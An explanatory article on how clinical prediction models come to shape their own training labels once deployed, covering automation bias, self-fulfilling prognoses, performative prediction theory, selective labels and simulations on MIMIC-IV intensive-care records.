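# Clinical AI retrained on decisions clinicians made with AI assistance

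## How a clinical model comes to shape its own training data

A clinical prediction model is a program that uses a patient's hospital data (such as age, blood results, X-ray images and medications) to make an estimate, such as the probability that the patient will develop septic shock within six hours or that a shadow on a lung is a tumour. Developers train the model on the records of past patients for whom the answer is already known, adjusting it until its output matches those recorded answers, called labels, as closely as possible. A model is deployed when clinicians see its output while they care for patients. Deployment is now common. In 2024, 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI inside their electronic record system, according to the US government's health technology office (ASTP, 2025).

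The developers, or the hospital itself, eventually fit the model again on newer records, which is called retraining or updating. Unlike the old records, the newer ones are influenced data, meaning that clinicians made them with the model's output in view. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on predictions that alter what they predict, defines a model feedback loop as a situation in which a model's training or validation data depend on decisions that its earlier predictions prompted. Hospitals also judge a model by comparing its output with the same records. If the output helped to produce those records, the model's score can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to its quality.

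### Where the labels come from

A radiologist's report, a diagnosis code and a death can all serve as labels, but they deserve different amounts of trust. The report is a judgement, and another radiologist might have read the same image differently. Diagnosis codes deserve less trust. Health care providers use them for billing (*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, 2020), and *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (Ghassemi, Naumann and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia code that may mean only that staff screened the patient for pneumonia. A missing code can mean either that the patient was healthy or that someone missed the disease.

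Death is the least disputable label, but whether a patient dies depends partly on care, and this was true long before hospitals had models. Ghassemi and colleagues describe an earlier pneumonia study in which patients with asthma died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A model fitted to those records will predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, as if asthma were protective.

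Clinicians' labels already contain errors before a model is deployed, but the model makes those errors correlated. When doctors misjudge patients independently, much of the error tends to average out in a large data set, but errors they make because they all saw the same output fall on exactly the patients the model got wrong. Retraining then fits these wrong labels as if they were a pattern in the disease.

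### From the screen to the record

A clinical model shapes its own training data most directly by influencing the clinician's judgement. Suppose a radiologist reads a chest X-ray on which the software has found nothing, agrees after a glance and signs it off as normal. If the X-ray did show a small tumour, the file now holds a wrong answer under a clinician's name, and a developer who gathers labels two years later cannot tell it from an independent reading. Retraining then pushes the next version towards calling such tumours normal. This is called error amplification, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer against one's own evidence or judgement, makes it worse. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes clinicians who accept an automated system's guidance and stop searching for confirming evidence, and cites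 reports that the effect is strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. These errors are hard to catch because a missed finding leaves nothing in the file to contradict the label until the patient comes back with symptoms.

When the label is an outcome such as death, a model can change the labels it is later trained on by influencing treatment, even if every outcome is recorded correctly. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only at 10% or above, so the patient does not get it, and dies. From 2020 to 2025 the same happens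 to other transplant patients. A model retrained on those years predicts 0% survival for such patients, partly because the hospital's rule denied them ECMO. If ECMO had improved in the meantime, the new data would not show the benefit for transplant patients, because none of them would have received it.

Challen and colleagues warned in 2019 that a clinical model's predictions could be self-fulfilling. In their example, a system predicts a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients, who then receive palliative instead of curative care, and their deaths reinforce what the system learned. Challen and colleagues expected this problem in the medium term, especially in systems that update very frequently or learn continuously.

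A prediction can also lead clinicians to prevent the outcome it forecasts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that forecasts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. A nurse or doctor sees a high probability, gives fluids and hydrocortisone at once, and the blood pressure holds. In the data, this patient has a high-risk prediction but no episode of low blood pressure. With enough such cases, the model appears to overestimate risk, so the models that prompt the most successful treatments may look the least accurate after deployment. A scoping review, *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, likewise warns that a model's performance can appear to decline when it is actually stable.

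A prediction of a bad outcome can help prevent that outcome or bring it about, depending largely on how clinicians use it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two policies. Giving cholesterol-lowering drugs to people at high risk of a heart attack tends to prevent the predicted event, whereas reserving ventilators for patients likely to do well, as doctors may in a pandemic, tends to produce the bad outcomes predicted for the others. In the paper's main example, a centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it uses a survival model to choose those expected to live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The centre therefore withholds treatment from the people it would have helped, their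 survival gets worse, and the model separates the two groups even more clearly than before.

### When no label exists

Acting on a model's prediction can prevent the collection of the data needed to learn from it. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) studies software that warns clinicians when a laboratory test's result is so predictable that ordering it is a waste. If the clinician takes the advice, the laboratory never runs the test and nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. The remaining labels come from patients about whom the model was unsure. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on Stanford records, for haematocrit, troponin I and sodium, and then deleted from the 2020 test data the results that an alert would have stopped. The models were unchanged, but without the easy cases their AUROC (a measure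 of how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) was up to 20% below its real value. A hospital that saw only the lower figure might withdraw a model that was working well.

Developers often give patients without a test result a negative label (Chang, 2022, *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*), which assumes that untested people are not ill. Under this convention, if a model's output leads a clinician to skip a test, the patient is labeled healthy in the next training set, whether or not they are ill.

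Dropping the untested patients is not safe either. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) adapted three electrocardiogram (ECG) models to predict which patients would go on to have a coronary stent or bypass. This label existed only for patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test. The models reached an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770 among those patients, but 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing, among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. The comparison is imperfect because the untested patients had no coronary label, so the researchers had to use major cardiac events within 30 days instead.

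The proposed explanation is that doctors choose which patients to test. They usually send a patient with a normal-looking ECG for catheterisation only when something else, such as symptoms or a blood marker, worries them. Tested patients with normal ECGs therefore have a higher rate of disease than is usual for people with normal ECGs, and a model trained on tested patients can learn to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign. Doctors' choices alone were enough to produce this pattern. A deployed ECG model that helped decide who went for catheterisation would add its own selection effect.

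Deployment also changes the inputs. According to the review *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, clinicians are far more likely to measure the variables a model needs once it is in use. If the model relied on the ordering of a test as a predictor, because doctors previously ordered that test only when they were worried, the order is no longer informative.

### One model, 1,000 patients, two records

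In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 would die without the model. The model flags 80 of those 100 and 180 of the 900 who would live. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) starts from similar numbers in a simulation on intensive-care records, with a mortality of about 10% and an initial false positive rate of 0.2.

The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags, here 180 of 900, or 0.20. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who lived. With a yes-or-no flag, only the patient who died is flagged in 64% of these pairs (0.8 × 0.8). Both or neither are flagged in another 32%, and these ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the model assigns a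 risk of 31% to flagged patients and 3% to the rest, it is well calibrated, because 80 of the 260 flagged patients and 20 of the other 740 would die.

Two hypothetical hospitals now show the flags to clinicians. In the first, clinicians respond by withdrawing care, and every false alarm ends in a death. In the second, they respond with treatment, and one correct alert in ten saves a life, an effective intervention rate of 0.1. The table compares the records the two hospitals would hold a year later.

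| | Output hidden | Every false alarm ends in death | One correct alert in ten saves a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 | 280 | 92 |
| Deaths among the 260 flagged | 80 (31%) | 260 (100%) | 72 (28%) |
| Deaths among the 740 others | 20 (3%) | 20 (3%) | 20 (3%) |
| False positive rate | 180 of 900 (0.20) | 0 of 720 (0) | 188 of 908 (0.21) |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The model appears to perform better at the hospital where 180 people died needlessly, because every flagged patient there died and so none counts as a false positive. Its measured performance falls slightly at the hospital that saved eight people. If both hospitals retrain the model, its risk estimate for patients like those flagged will rise from 31% towards 100% at the first hospital and fall to 28% at the second. The model's ability to tell who would have died under the old care is the same at both hospitals.

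Adam and colleagues explain that only false alarms change the number of deaths in the first hospital, because correctly flagged patients would have died anyway and patients whose deaths the model missed die despite treatment. The 280 deaths are an upper limit, since no ward withdraws care on every alert. If a share *w* of false alarms ends in death and a share *e* of correct alerts saves a life, the total number of deaths is 100 + 180*w* − 80*e*. If *e* is one in ten, 8 fatal false alarms out of 180 bring the total back to 100, and a hospital monitoring its overall mortality would see no change.

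Label copying can be illustrated with the same numbers. Suppose a model reads scans from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease, and the clinicians accept every output. The record would then contain 260 positive cases, of which only 80 are real, and would list 20 patients with the disease as healthy. Measured against that record, the model has an AUROC of 1.

### Why hospitals retrain at all

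Never updating the model would break the loop, but a fixed model becomes outdated. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) lists what can change around it: patient populations, environmental exposures, clinical practice, health policy, patients' preferences, and the way staff and software capture information. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives examples. A hospital may replace its record software, so that the same facts arrive in a new format. A wealthier population may move into the neighbourhood and bring a different mix of diseases. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, leading people who would not otherwise have come to ask for a check.

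EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying from heart surgery, is the standard example of a score that became inaccurate over time. Surgical results improved quickly and its predictions stopped matching them, yet its successor appeared only in 2012, some 13 years after the original (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021, *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*). The British heart-disease score QRISK, by contrast, now gets a yearly update. A model's performance can also change suddenly. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) follows a suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In its first year, clinicians had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the monthly figure jumped, and its median from then on was 136, because the hospital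 had begun applying the model to a much broader group of patients. Among the original group it stayed near 22.

Ordinary drift and the model's own influence can look identical in the data. Fewer deaths than predicted may mean that surgeons have improved, in which case the model should lower its estimates. It may also mean that clinicians are acting on the alerts, and then lowering the estimates is a mistake, because the risk stays low only while the alerts continue. In the second hospital above, if a retrained model stopped flagging such patients, the eight deaths would recur. Davis and colleagues call this updating away useful signals, and they list separating the two causes as an open research problem. Their data include a mild example. For a readmission score at Vanderbilt, observed readmissions may have begun to fall below the expected number in the last year of study, which could reflect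 better care or a worse fit.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers on the cost of maintaining such systems, warned that live systems that update over time often end up influencing their own behaviour. It added that the effect is harder to detect when it builds up gradually, as it may when updates are infrequent. This is a good fit for hospitals, where most models stay fixed between occasional updates. The paper separated direct loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data, from hidden loops, in which two systems affect each other through the world. A hospital that runs a sepsis alert and a separate mortality score on the same ward could have both kinds.

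### What a silent trial leaves out

Before showing a model to clinicians, careful hospitals run it in the background on live patients, log its output and compare it with what happens. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines this kind of test, called a silent trial or shadow mode, as one that has no effect on patient care. Silent trials catch many problems. In *The silent trial*, a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants fell from an AUROC of 0.90 in development to 0.50 on live patients, which is no better than chance. The developers traced the fall to differences in the infants' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the image format. After they corrected for these, the model reached 0.85 to 0.91 on two silent data sets. However, Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a global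 review found huge variation in how teams run silent trials and no clear guidelines for them.

Even a well-run silent trial cannot reveal the loop, because the loop depends on staff seeing the model's output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* lists as a safety advantage of shadow mode that hidden outputs eliminate the risk of automation bias, but hiding them also makes that bias impossible to measure. In the 1,000-patient example, a silent trial would record 100 deaths, a false positive rate of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.80 at both hospitals, including the one where 180 more patients would die once staff could see the flags. In what *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* calls human-in-the-loop use, staff see the output and the hospital can log what they accept, edit or override. Evidence about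 how staff respond starts to accumulate only then, when the new records also become influenced data.

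## What theory predicts when a model is retrained on data it influenced

The idea that putting a prediction model into use is itself an intervention goes back at least to the 1990s, as van Amsterdam and colleagues point out. Its consequences for updating models drew little notice in medicine until Lenert, Matheny and Walsh published *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* in 2019. They argued that when a model helps avert outcomes, the link between its predictors and the outcome weakens, so the most effective models appear to degrade fastest. They warned that refitting a degraded model may not be the best response, and recommended modelling the treatment together with the outcome.

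Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) accepted this diagnosis in their reply, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed*, but argued that modelling treatments directly is not enough. If a developer adds a column recording who received a drug, an ordinary regression can make the drug appear harmful, because doctors give it to the patients who look worst, and those patients may die more often than untreated ones. Adjusting for how ill each patient looked helps less when treatment is given over several days, because the blood pressure that prompts a second dose is partly the result of the first. Statisticians call this time-dependent confounding, and it requires specialist causal methods.

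Sperrin and colleagues argue that doctors who use a risk alert mainly need the treatment-naive risk, the chance of the outcome if nobody intervenes. A model that does not estimate this will give low scores to patients in danger, such as the pneumonia patients with asthma, because doctors treated similar patients in the past. Updating a successful model makes the error larger, since the old version prompted some of that treatment. They also favour continuous updating, because hospitals tend to notice and act on a decline in a model's performance too late, but they want it combined with causal methods. Without those methods, frequent updates would probably make the error arrive sooner.

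### Advice that alternates

Suppose a group of patients each have a 0.40 risk of dying without treatment. Treatment halves that risk, and doctors treat anyone the model scores above 0.30. The first model, fitted to records from before deployment, correctly scores these patients at 0.40, so doctors treat them and 20% die. The developer refits the model on the new records, and the new version scores similar patients at 0.20. That is below the threshold, so doctors stop treating them and 40% die. The next version returns to 0.40, treatment resumes, and the advice alternates for as long as retraining continues. Out of every 1,000 such patients, 200 die in one period and 400 in the next, an average of 300. Without retraining, 200 would die in every period.

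The developer fits every version exactly to its training records. After deployment, the first version appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two and the second to underestimate it by a factor of two, so the monitoring results seem to justify each update.

The underlying problem is that the old and new scores estimate different quantities, as Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) explain in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. Write Y for the outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if not) and X for the patient's recorded features. The first score, ρ₀, estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome among patients with features X, which for a yes-or-no outcome is their risk. The second score, ρ₁, estimates E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)], where do(ρ₀) means that doctors received the old score. So ρ₁ is correct for a hospital where doctors still see ρ₀, but the update removes ρ₀, and ρ₁ then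 describes a situation that no longer exists. Liley and colleagues call this kind of update naive model replacement.

One of their examples is a score for emergency hospital admissions. The score shows that a drug raises the risk, so doctors take patients off it and admissions fall. The developer then fits a new score to the admissions that followed, using features recorded at the start of the period, when patients were still on the drug. Many patients listed as taking the drug did well after stopping it, so the new score understates its danger, and doctors who rely on the score have less reason to stop the drug. Their simpler example is flu. A risk assessment leads to widespread vaccination, flu becomes rarer, and a new assessment could suggest that nobody needs the vaccine.

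The same mechanism can make a better statistical method look worse. Liley and colleagues simulated patients with two features and a risk that followed a logistic curve. A crude first score, fitted to 100 patients, could take only two values (0.73 and 0.20 in one run), and its average distance from the true risk was 0.124. Logistic regression, which matches the shape of the true curve, would have reduced that error to 0.056 if nobody had acted on the first score. But the simulated doctors did act on it, which changed the shape of the curve, and the logistic model's error was 0.197. A hospital that compared 0.124 with 0.197 would keep the crude score. The simulation is harsh because its doctors also shift effort away from low-scoring patients, whose risk then rises. Liley and colleagues defend this by arguing that a risk score usually redistributes care rather than adding to it.

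### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) named and formalized the general problem in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative when it changes the distribution of the data it is about. If θ is a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, then D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that results when people act on that model's predictions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* distinguishes two ways this distribution can change. In a hospital, a triage system may change which patients arrive, and an alert may change the outcomes of patients with the same features.

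A loss, ℓ(Z; θ), measures how badly the model does on a single record Z. Its average over the data that the model itself brings about is the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Ordinary training treats the data as fixed. Here θ appears twice, because a change of model changes both the predictions and the records. Repeated risk minimisation is the formal version of retraining, in which each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous one produced:

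θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ).

Retraining settles when it reaches a performatively stable model, which is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. Refitting on that data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit. The loss's minimum curvature, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the model departs from the best fit, and β limits how fast the loss's slope can change when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so if that ratio is 0.5, the distance at least halves. If any one of the conditions is dropped, there are cases in which retraining never settles.

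For a single risk estimate fitted by squared error, β and γ are equal and the condition becomes ε < 1, meaning that raising the score by one percentage point must change the observed risk by less than one point. The alternating example breaks this condition at the threshold, where raising the score from 0.30 to 0.31 lowers the observed risk by 20 points, from 0.40 to 0.20. No stable model exists because no score equals the risk it leads to.

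If doctors respond gradually to the score, the model's predictions can settle at a stable value. Suppose the share of patients they treat rises in proportion to the score, from nobody at 0 to everybody at 0.40. The observed risk is then 0.40 − 0.5ρ, where ρ is the score. Successive versions of the model predict 0.40, 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.275, and eventually settle at about 0.27. But if doctors moved from treating nobody to treating everybody within a band of 20 percentage points or less centred on 0.30, such as 0.25 to 0.35, the predictions would alternate between 0.40 and 0.20 indefinitely.

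Liley and colleagues reach the same boundary from medical assumptions. They suppose that a higher score always leads to more treatment and that more treatment always lowers risk, so exactly one score matches the risk that results when clinicians act on it. If treatment increases gradually enough with the score, successive versions of the model approach that score, alternating above and below it. If treatment increases too steeply, they end up alternating between two values. Whether retraining settles therefore depends on how sharply real clinicians change their treatment around a threshold, which can only be determined by measuring their behavior.

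### A stable model can be a bad one

With the gradual doctors, retraining settles at a score of 0.27, which is perfectly calibrated because 27% of these patients die. But the doctors now treat only two thirds of them. If the developer had kept the original score of 0.40, doctors would have treated everyone and 20% would have died. Retraining therefore causes about 67 more deaths per 1,000 patients in every later period. A doctor who sees 0.27 also cannot tell that it combines a risk of 0.20 with treatment and 0.40 without. Liley and colleagues give a counterexample showing that retraining can converge without minimising bad outcomes for a given budget of care. They acknowledge that stability has a practical advantage, because people tend to trust a model that does not keep changing.

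A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all possible models, with each model judged on the data it would itself produce. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that neither stability nor optimality implies the other in general. Stability is easy to check because it takes only the data from one deployed model, but checking optimality requires knowing how every alternative would have changed the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how strongly the loss reacts to a change in the data. This bound guarantees little if the model's influence is large, and Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal.

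Neither standard measures patients' health. Performative risk measures prediction error, so an outcome that is easy to predict scores well whether it is good or bad. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate optimality with a biased coin whose bias shifts towards the forecast. If the coin's own bias and the forecast's effect on it are both set to 0.2, the stable forecast for heads is 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, but heads comes up 77% of the time. The optimal forecast has a slightly lower average error because exaggerating the forecast makes the coin more predictable. If heads meant death, the optimal model would cause a higher death rate in the high-risk group than the stable model.

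In the life-support case of Balcarcel and colleagues, patients whose predicted survival is below 10% do not receive ECMO, which turns a 9% survival estimate into 0%. Suppose that none of these patients survives without ECMO, and that ECMO improves until 30% would survive with it. A prediction of 0% leads to no ECMO and no survivors, so its squared error is zero. A prediction of 30% leads to ECMO and 30% survival, so it is stable too, but its average squared error is 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7). The model that minimizes performative risk is therefore the one under which every patient dies. Retraining that starts from 9% goes to 0% and stays there, however much ECMO improves.

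In the alternating example, each treatment pushes the next estimate back across the threshold, but withholding ECMO pushes it further away and locks the decision in. Balcarcel and colleagues attribute this lock-in to an assumption that patients with a high risk of death benefit little from treatment. That may be true of a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, but others may benefit from ECMO despite a high risk of death.

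A measured error that shrinks towards zero therefore doesn't always mean the model is improving. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) studies a system that mixes its predictions into the next round's data. It gives conditions under which the distribution of the model's errors collapses to a spike at zero, and others under which it spreads out without limit. It links the collapse to users who follow the predictions closely. Its experiments used only synthetic data.

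*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) considers a model that estimates E[Y | X, do(D = 0)], the risk if the hospital had not deployed the system (D = 0). Under its conditions, a developer can re-estimate this risk from outcomes recorded during deployment and pre-deployment patient data that lack outcomes, so retraining returns roughly the same model. That model does not minimise performative risk. In the alternating example, it keeps the score at 0.40, which has an average squared error of 0.20 once doctors treat everyone, while a score of 0.31 would lead to the same treatment with an error of 0.17. A developer who selects models by their error after deployment would therefore reject the 0.40 score, even though it is the only one of the two that gives the risk without treatment.

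### What accuracy after deployment can reveal

Van Amsterdam and colleagues ask whether a hospital could detect a harmful model from its performance. They study a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature and one treatment, which doctors previously gave to everyone or to no one. The new model uses the feature to decide who gets the treatment. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if outcomes for some group get worse. A model can be both, and its AUROC on historical data does not help rule out harm, because the conditions for harm do not depend on it.

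Whether a change in AUROC is good or bad depends on whom the model selects for treatment and on what doctors did before. The table gives the result for each combination.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
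| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

Cholesterol-lowering drugs belong in the first row. If they work, the heart attack rate among high-risk patients falls towards the rate among everyone else. This benefit makes the two groups harder to tell apart, which lowers the AUROC. The palliative radiotherapy example belongs in the last row. When a treatment helps everyone at least a little and doctors reserve it for patients with a good prognosis, the AUROC cannot fall. A hospital that watches only the AUROC would therefore be reassured whether it had extended care or withdrawn it.

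Van Amsterdam and colleagues also simulated the setting with ordinary treatment effects, keeping only treatments that help on average. Some models were harmful even though their AUROC rose by more than 0.1, and this did not require the treatment to work very differently in the two groups. The table is less useful in practice than it looks, because few hospitals treat everyone or no one before adopting a model. The proof does not cover continuous features, clinicians who sometimes ignore the threshold, or earlier policies of treating only some patients.

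Their result on calibration is stricter. If a model is calibrated on historical data and remains calibrated after doctors start using it, then for every group of patients, either the treatment decision did not change or it changed where the treatment has no effect. In the 0.40 example, a score that still matched a 40% death rate after deployment would mean that doctors had ignored it or that the treatment did not work. Unchanged calibration, which hospitals normally read as a sign that a model is working well, here means that the model made no difference to outcomes. With many features the conclusion is weaker, because patients with the same score could include some whom the model helped and others whom it harmed, and the two changes could cancel out.

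This is consistent with Perdomo and colleagues, whose stable models are calibrated on the data they produce. The score of 0.27 matches the death rate after deployment but not the 40% rate that would occur without treatment, so it fails the first half of van Amsterdam and colleagues' condition.

### Stable signals and missing labels

Earlier guarantees required the model's influence on the data to be small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that under some conditions retraining can settle even when that influence is very large. He assumes that after a model h is deployed, the average outcome for patients with features X is

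E[Y | X] = α·f\*(X) + β·h(X).

The function f\* is the stable signal, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, and α > 0 is its strength. The coefficient β (different from Perdomo and colleagues' β) measures how strongly the prediction moves the outcome. It is positive when predictions are self-fulfilling and negative when they help avert the outcome. The gradual doctors fit this form exactly, with α·f\* = 0.40 and β = −0.5.

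Plain retraining converges here only if β lies between −1 and 1. Hardt adds a penalty, δ, on large predictions, and proves that retraining then converges whenever |β| < 1 + δ. A developer can therefore make retraining converge for any amount of influence by choosing a large enough penalty. The final model is proportional to f\*, so it ranks patients in the same order as the stable signal, even if most of the variation in the data came from the model.

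The ranking stays the same, but the scores no longer match the death rates. With δ = 1, the gradual doctors' score would settle at 0.16 while 32% of the patients died. Hardt shows how to correct for this by using three successive versions of the model to recover both β and the stable part. The unpenalised versions above were 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30. Dividing the second change (+0.10) by the first (−0.20) gives β = −0.5. The stable part is then 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40, which is the untreated risk. In principle, a hospital could calculate this figure from its archive of old models.

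The calculation assumes that the outcome responds linearly to the prediction. If doctors instead apply a threshold, successive versions predict 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40, and the formula gives β = −1 and an untreated risk of 0.60, 50% above the true value of 0.40. The ranking also depends on β being the same for everyone. A patient with an untreated risk of 0.40 whom the gradual doctors treat ends up at 0.27, below a patient with an untreated risk of 0.30 who has no available treatment and stays at 0.30. Hardt's analysis allows β to differ between patients, and he notes that the stable model then need not be proportional to the signal. He also assumes that every kind of patient keeps appearing in the data and that the developer sees an outcome for each of them.

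Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) drop that last assumption in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In their setting, the decision-maker sees a label only for people whose score reaches a threshold. They give the example of patients who never have a diagnostic test, although their experiments concern lending. Retraining on the visible labels alone can then end at a model as far from the stable one as the parameter range allows.

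The proof uses a small example, restated here in medical terms. Every patient has the disease, 90% are of one type and 10% of another, and the model can only adjust the weight it gives to the type. With any positive weight, the 10% reach the threshold for testing and all test positive, so retraining raises the weight as far as it will go. If the limit is 3, the model gives the tested patients a 95% chance of disease and the untested ones 5%, though all of them are ill. With labels for everyone, retraining would have set the weight to zero. The model affects who is tested but not who is ill. The example is contrived, since adding a constant term would let the model predict that everyone is ill, but it proves that the usual guarantee of convergence fails once labels are missing.

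Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy keeps retraining within a bounded distance of the stable model, provided the developer can give a range that contains each untested patient's true probability. Hospitals would struggle to justify useful ranges, because doctors choose whom to test partly from unrecorded symptoms. But doctors also test some low-scoring patients, which gives hospitals labels they would not have under the theory's strict threshold.

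### Where hospitals depart from the theory

In basic performative prediction, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment responds to each model as though it were the first one deployed. Clinicians, however, remember earlier versions. A doctor who spent a year treating a certain kind of patient as high risk may well continue after an update lowers the score, which would dampen the alternation, and a doctor who saw many false alarms from one version may distrust the next. Lasting treatment effects are less of an obstacle to the theory, because Liley and colleagues show that their equations also describe a setting in which the same patients return each time and the effects of earlier treatment remain.

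Most of these results also assume that only the model changes. If surgery improves between two updates, Hardt's calculation can no longer separate the model's influence from the improvement.

The main theorems also assume unlimited data. Perdomo and colleagues extend theirs to finite samples, but their guarantee requires a number of records in each round that grows exponentially with the number of variables per record. That many records is sufficient, and real models may need far fewer, but few hospital models have enough for the guarantee to apply.

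Repeated risk minimisation uses only the newest data, but a developer may instead add new records to old ones. Pooling the data this way does not stop the alternation in the earlier example. If every period contributes equally, successive versions give scores of 0.40, 0.30, 0.33, 0.30 and 0.32. Doctors treat only when the score is above 0.30, so they treat under the first, third and fifth versions but not the second and fourth. The estimates appear to be settling, but treatment for these patients still switches on or off with every update.

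## Simulations in which the model's errors become labels

The theory shows that retraining can settle, alternate or diverge, depending on quantities that hospitals rarely measure. Simulations on real patient records give a better idea of how fast an ordinary clinical model could go wrong. The most detailed come from Adam and colleagues, whose 2020 paper supplied the starting numbers for the 1,000-patient example above.

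### From false alarm to recorded death

Adam and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. They kept patients with more than 48 hours of data, which left 31,269 stays with 47 variables each, such as heart rate, blood pressure and creatinine. About 10% of the patients died, and the models had to predict which ones. The simulation then repeats four steps:

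1. A new batch of patients arrives, and the current model flags everyone whose score is above a threshold.
2. If the model flags a patient who in fact survived, the program tosses a weighted coin. With probability *p*, which stands for the clinician's trust in the model, the patient's label changes from "survived" to "died". All other labels stay as they were.
3. The developer updates the model on the altered labels.
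4. The developer resets the threshold so that the model again flags a fixed share of survivors, such as 20%, in the original training data and the new batch combined.

A changed label represents a patient whom the model wrongly marked as dying, and who therefore received palliative care and died. At *p* = 1, which Adam and colleagues call blind trust, every false alarm has this result. Test patients keep their true labels, so the simulation can measure a model's real performance, which a hospital in this situation could not observe. Adam and colleagues ran each experiment with ten random seeds.

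### Why the AUROC stayed stable

In one experiment, Adam and colleagues shuffled the stays so that the patient population would not change over time. They then trained a logistic regression on 10% of the stays, updated it on another 70% and tested it on the rest. The false positive rate started at 0.2 and rose with each update, while the AUROC hardly changed.

The AUROC changed little because it depends only on the order in which the model ranks patients, and the updates left that order roughly intact. They did change the point at which the model started to flag people. Step 4 was meant to keep this point fixed, but it relied on labels that the model had already altered.

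If all 180 false alarms in the 1,000-patient example end in death, the hospital records 720 survivors and a false positive rate of zero. To bring the rate back to 0.20, the developer lowers the threshold until the model flags 144 of the 720. Among new patients like the original 900, the model will now flag 180 + 144 = 324 who would have lived, a real rate of 0.36. If clinicians act on all of those alarms, the next reset raises the rate to 0.49, and after ten updates it is 0.91, although the developer aimed for 0.20 each time. This example exaggerates how fast the rate rises because it resets the threshold on the newest records alone, whereas Adam and colleagues also included the original, uncorrupted ones. When they never reset the threshold, the effect was even stronger.

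Adam and colleagues conclude that the AUROC is a misleading way to compare deployed models, since every deployed model works at a particular threshold. They recommend the false positive rate instead, but it only helps if someone measures it on clean labels, because it would look perfect on the hospital's own records. Calibration also worsened after the updates.

The feedback loop can lower AUROC in some models. A logistic regression can only tilt or shift a single boundary, so its ranking is hard to disturb. More flexible models can learn the exact region that their predecessor flagged, and their AUROC on clean labels fell in later experiments.

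### Why a model that was never updated did better

Adam and colleagues next ordered the stays by year and compared three random forests, a type of model that averages many decision trees. The first was trained on data up to 1997 and never updated. The second was updated with each new year of data and its true labels, and it performed much better than the first. The third was updated with the same years of data, but with labels that its own false alarms had changed, and it performed worse than the first.

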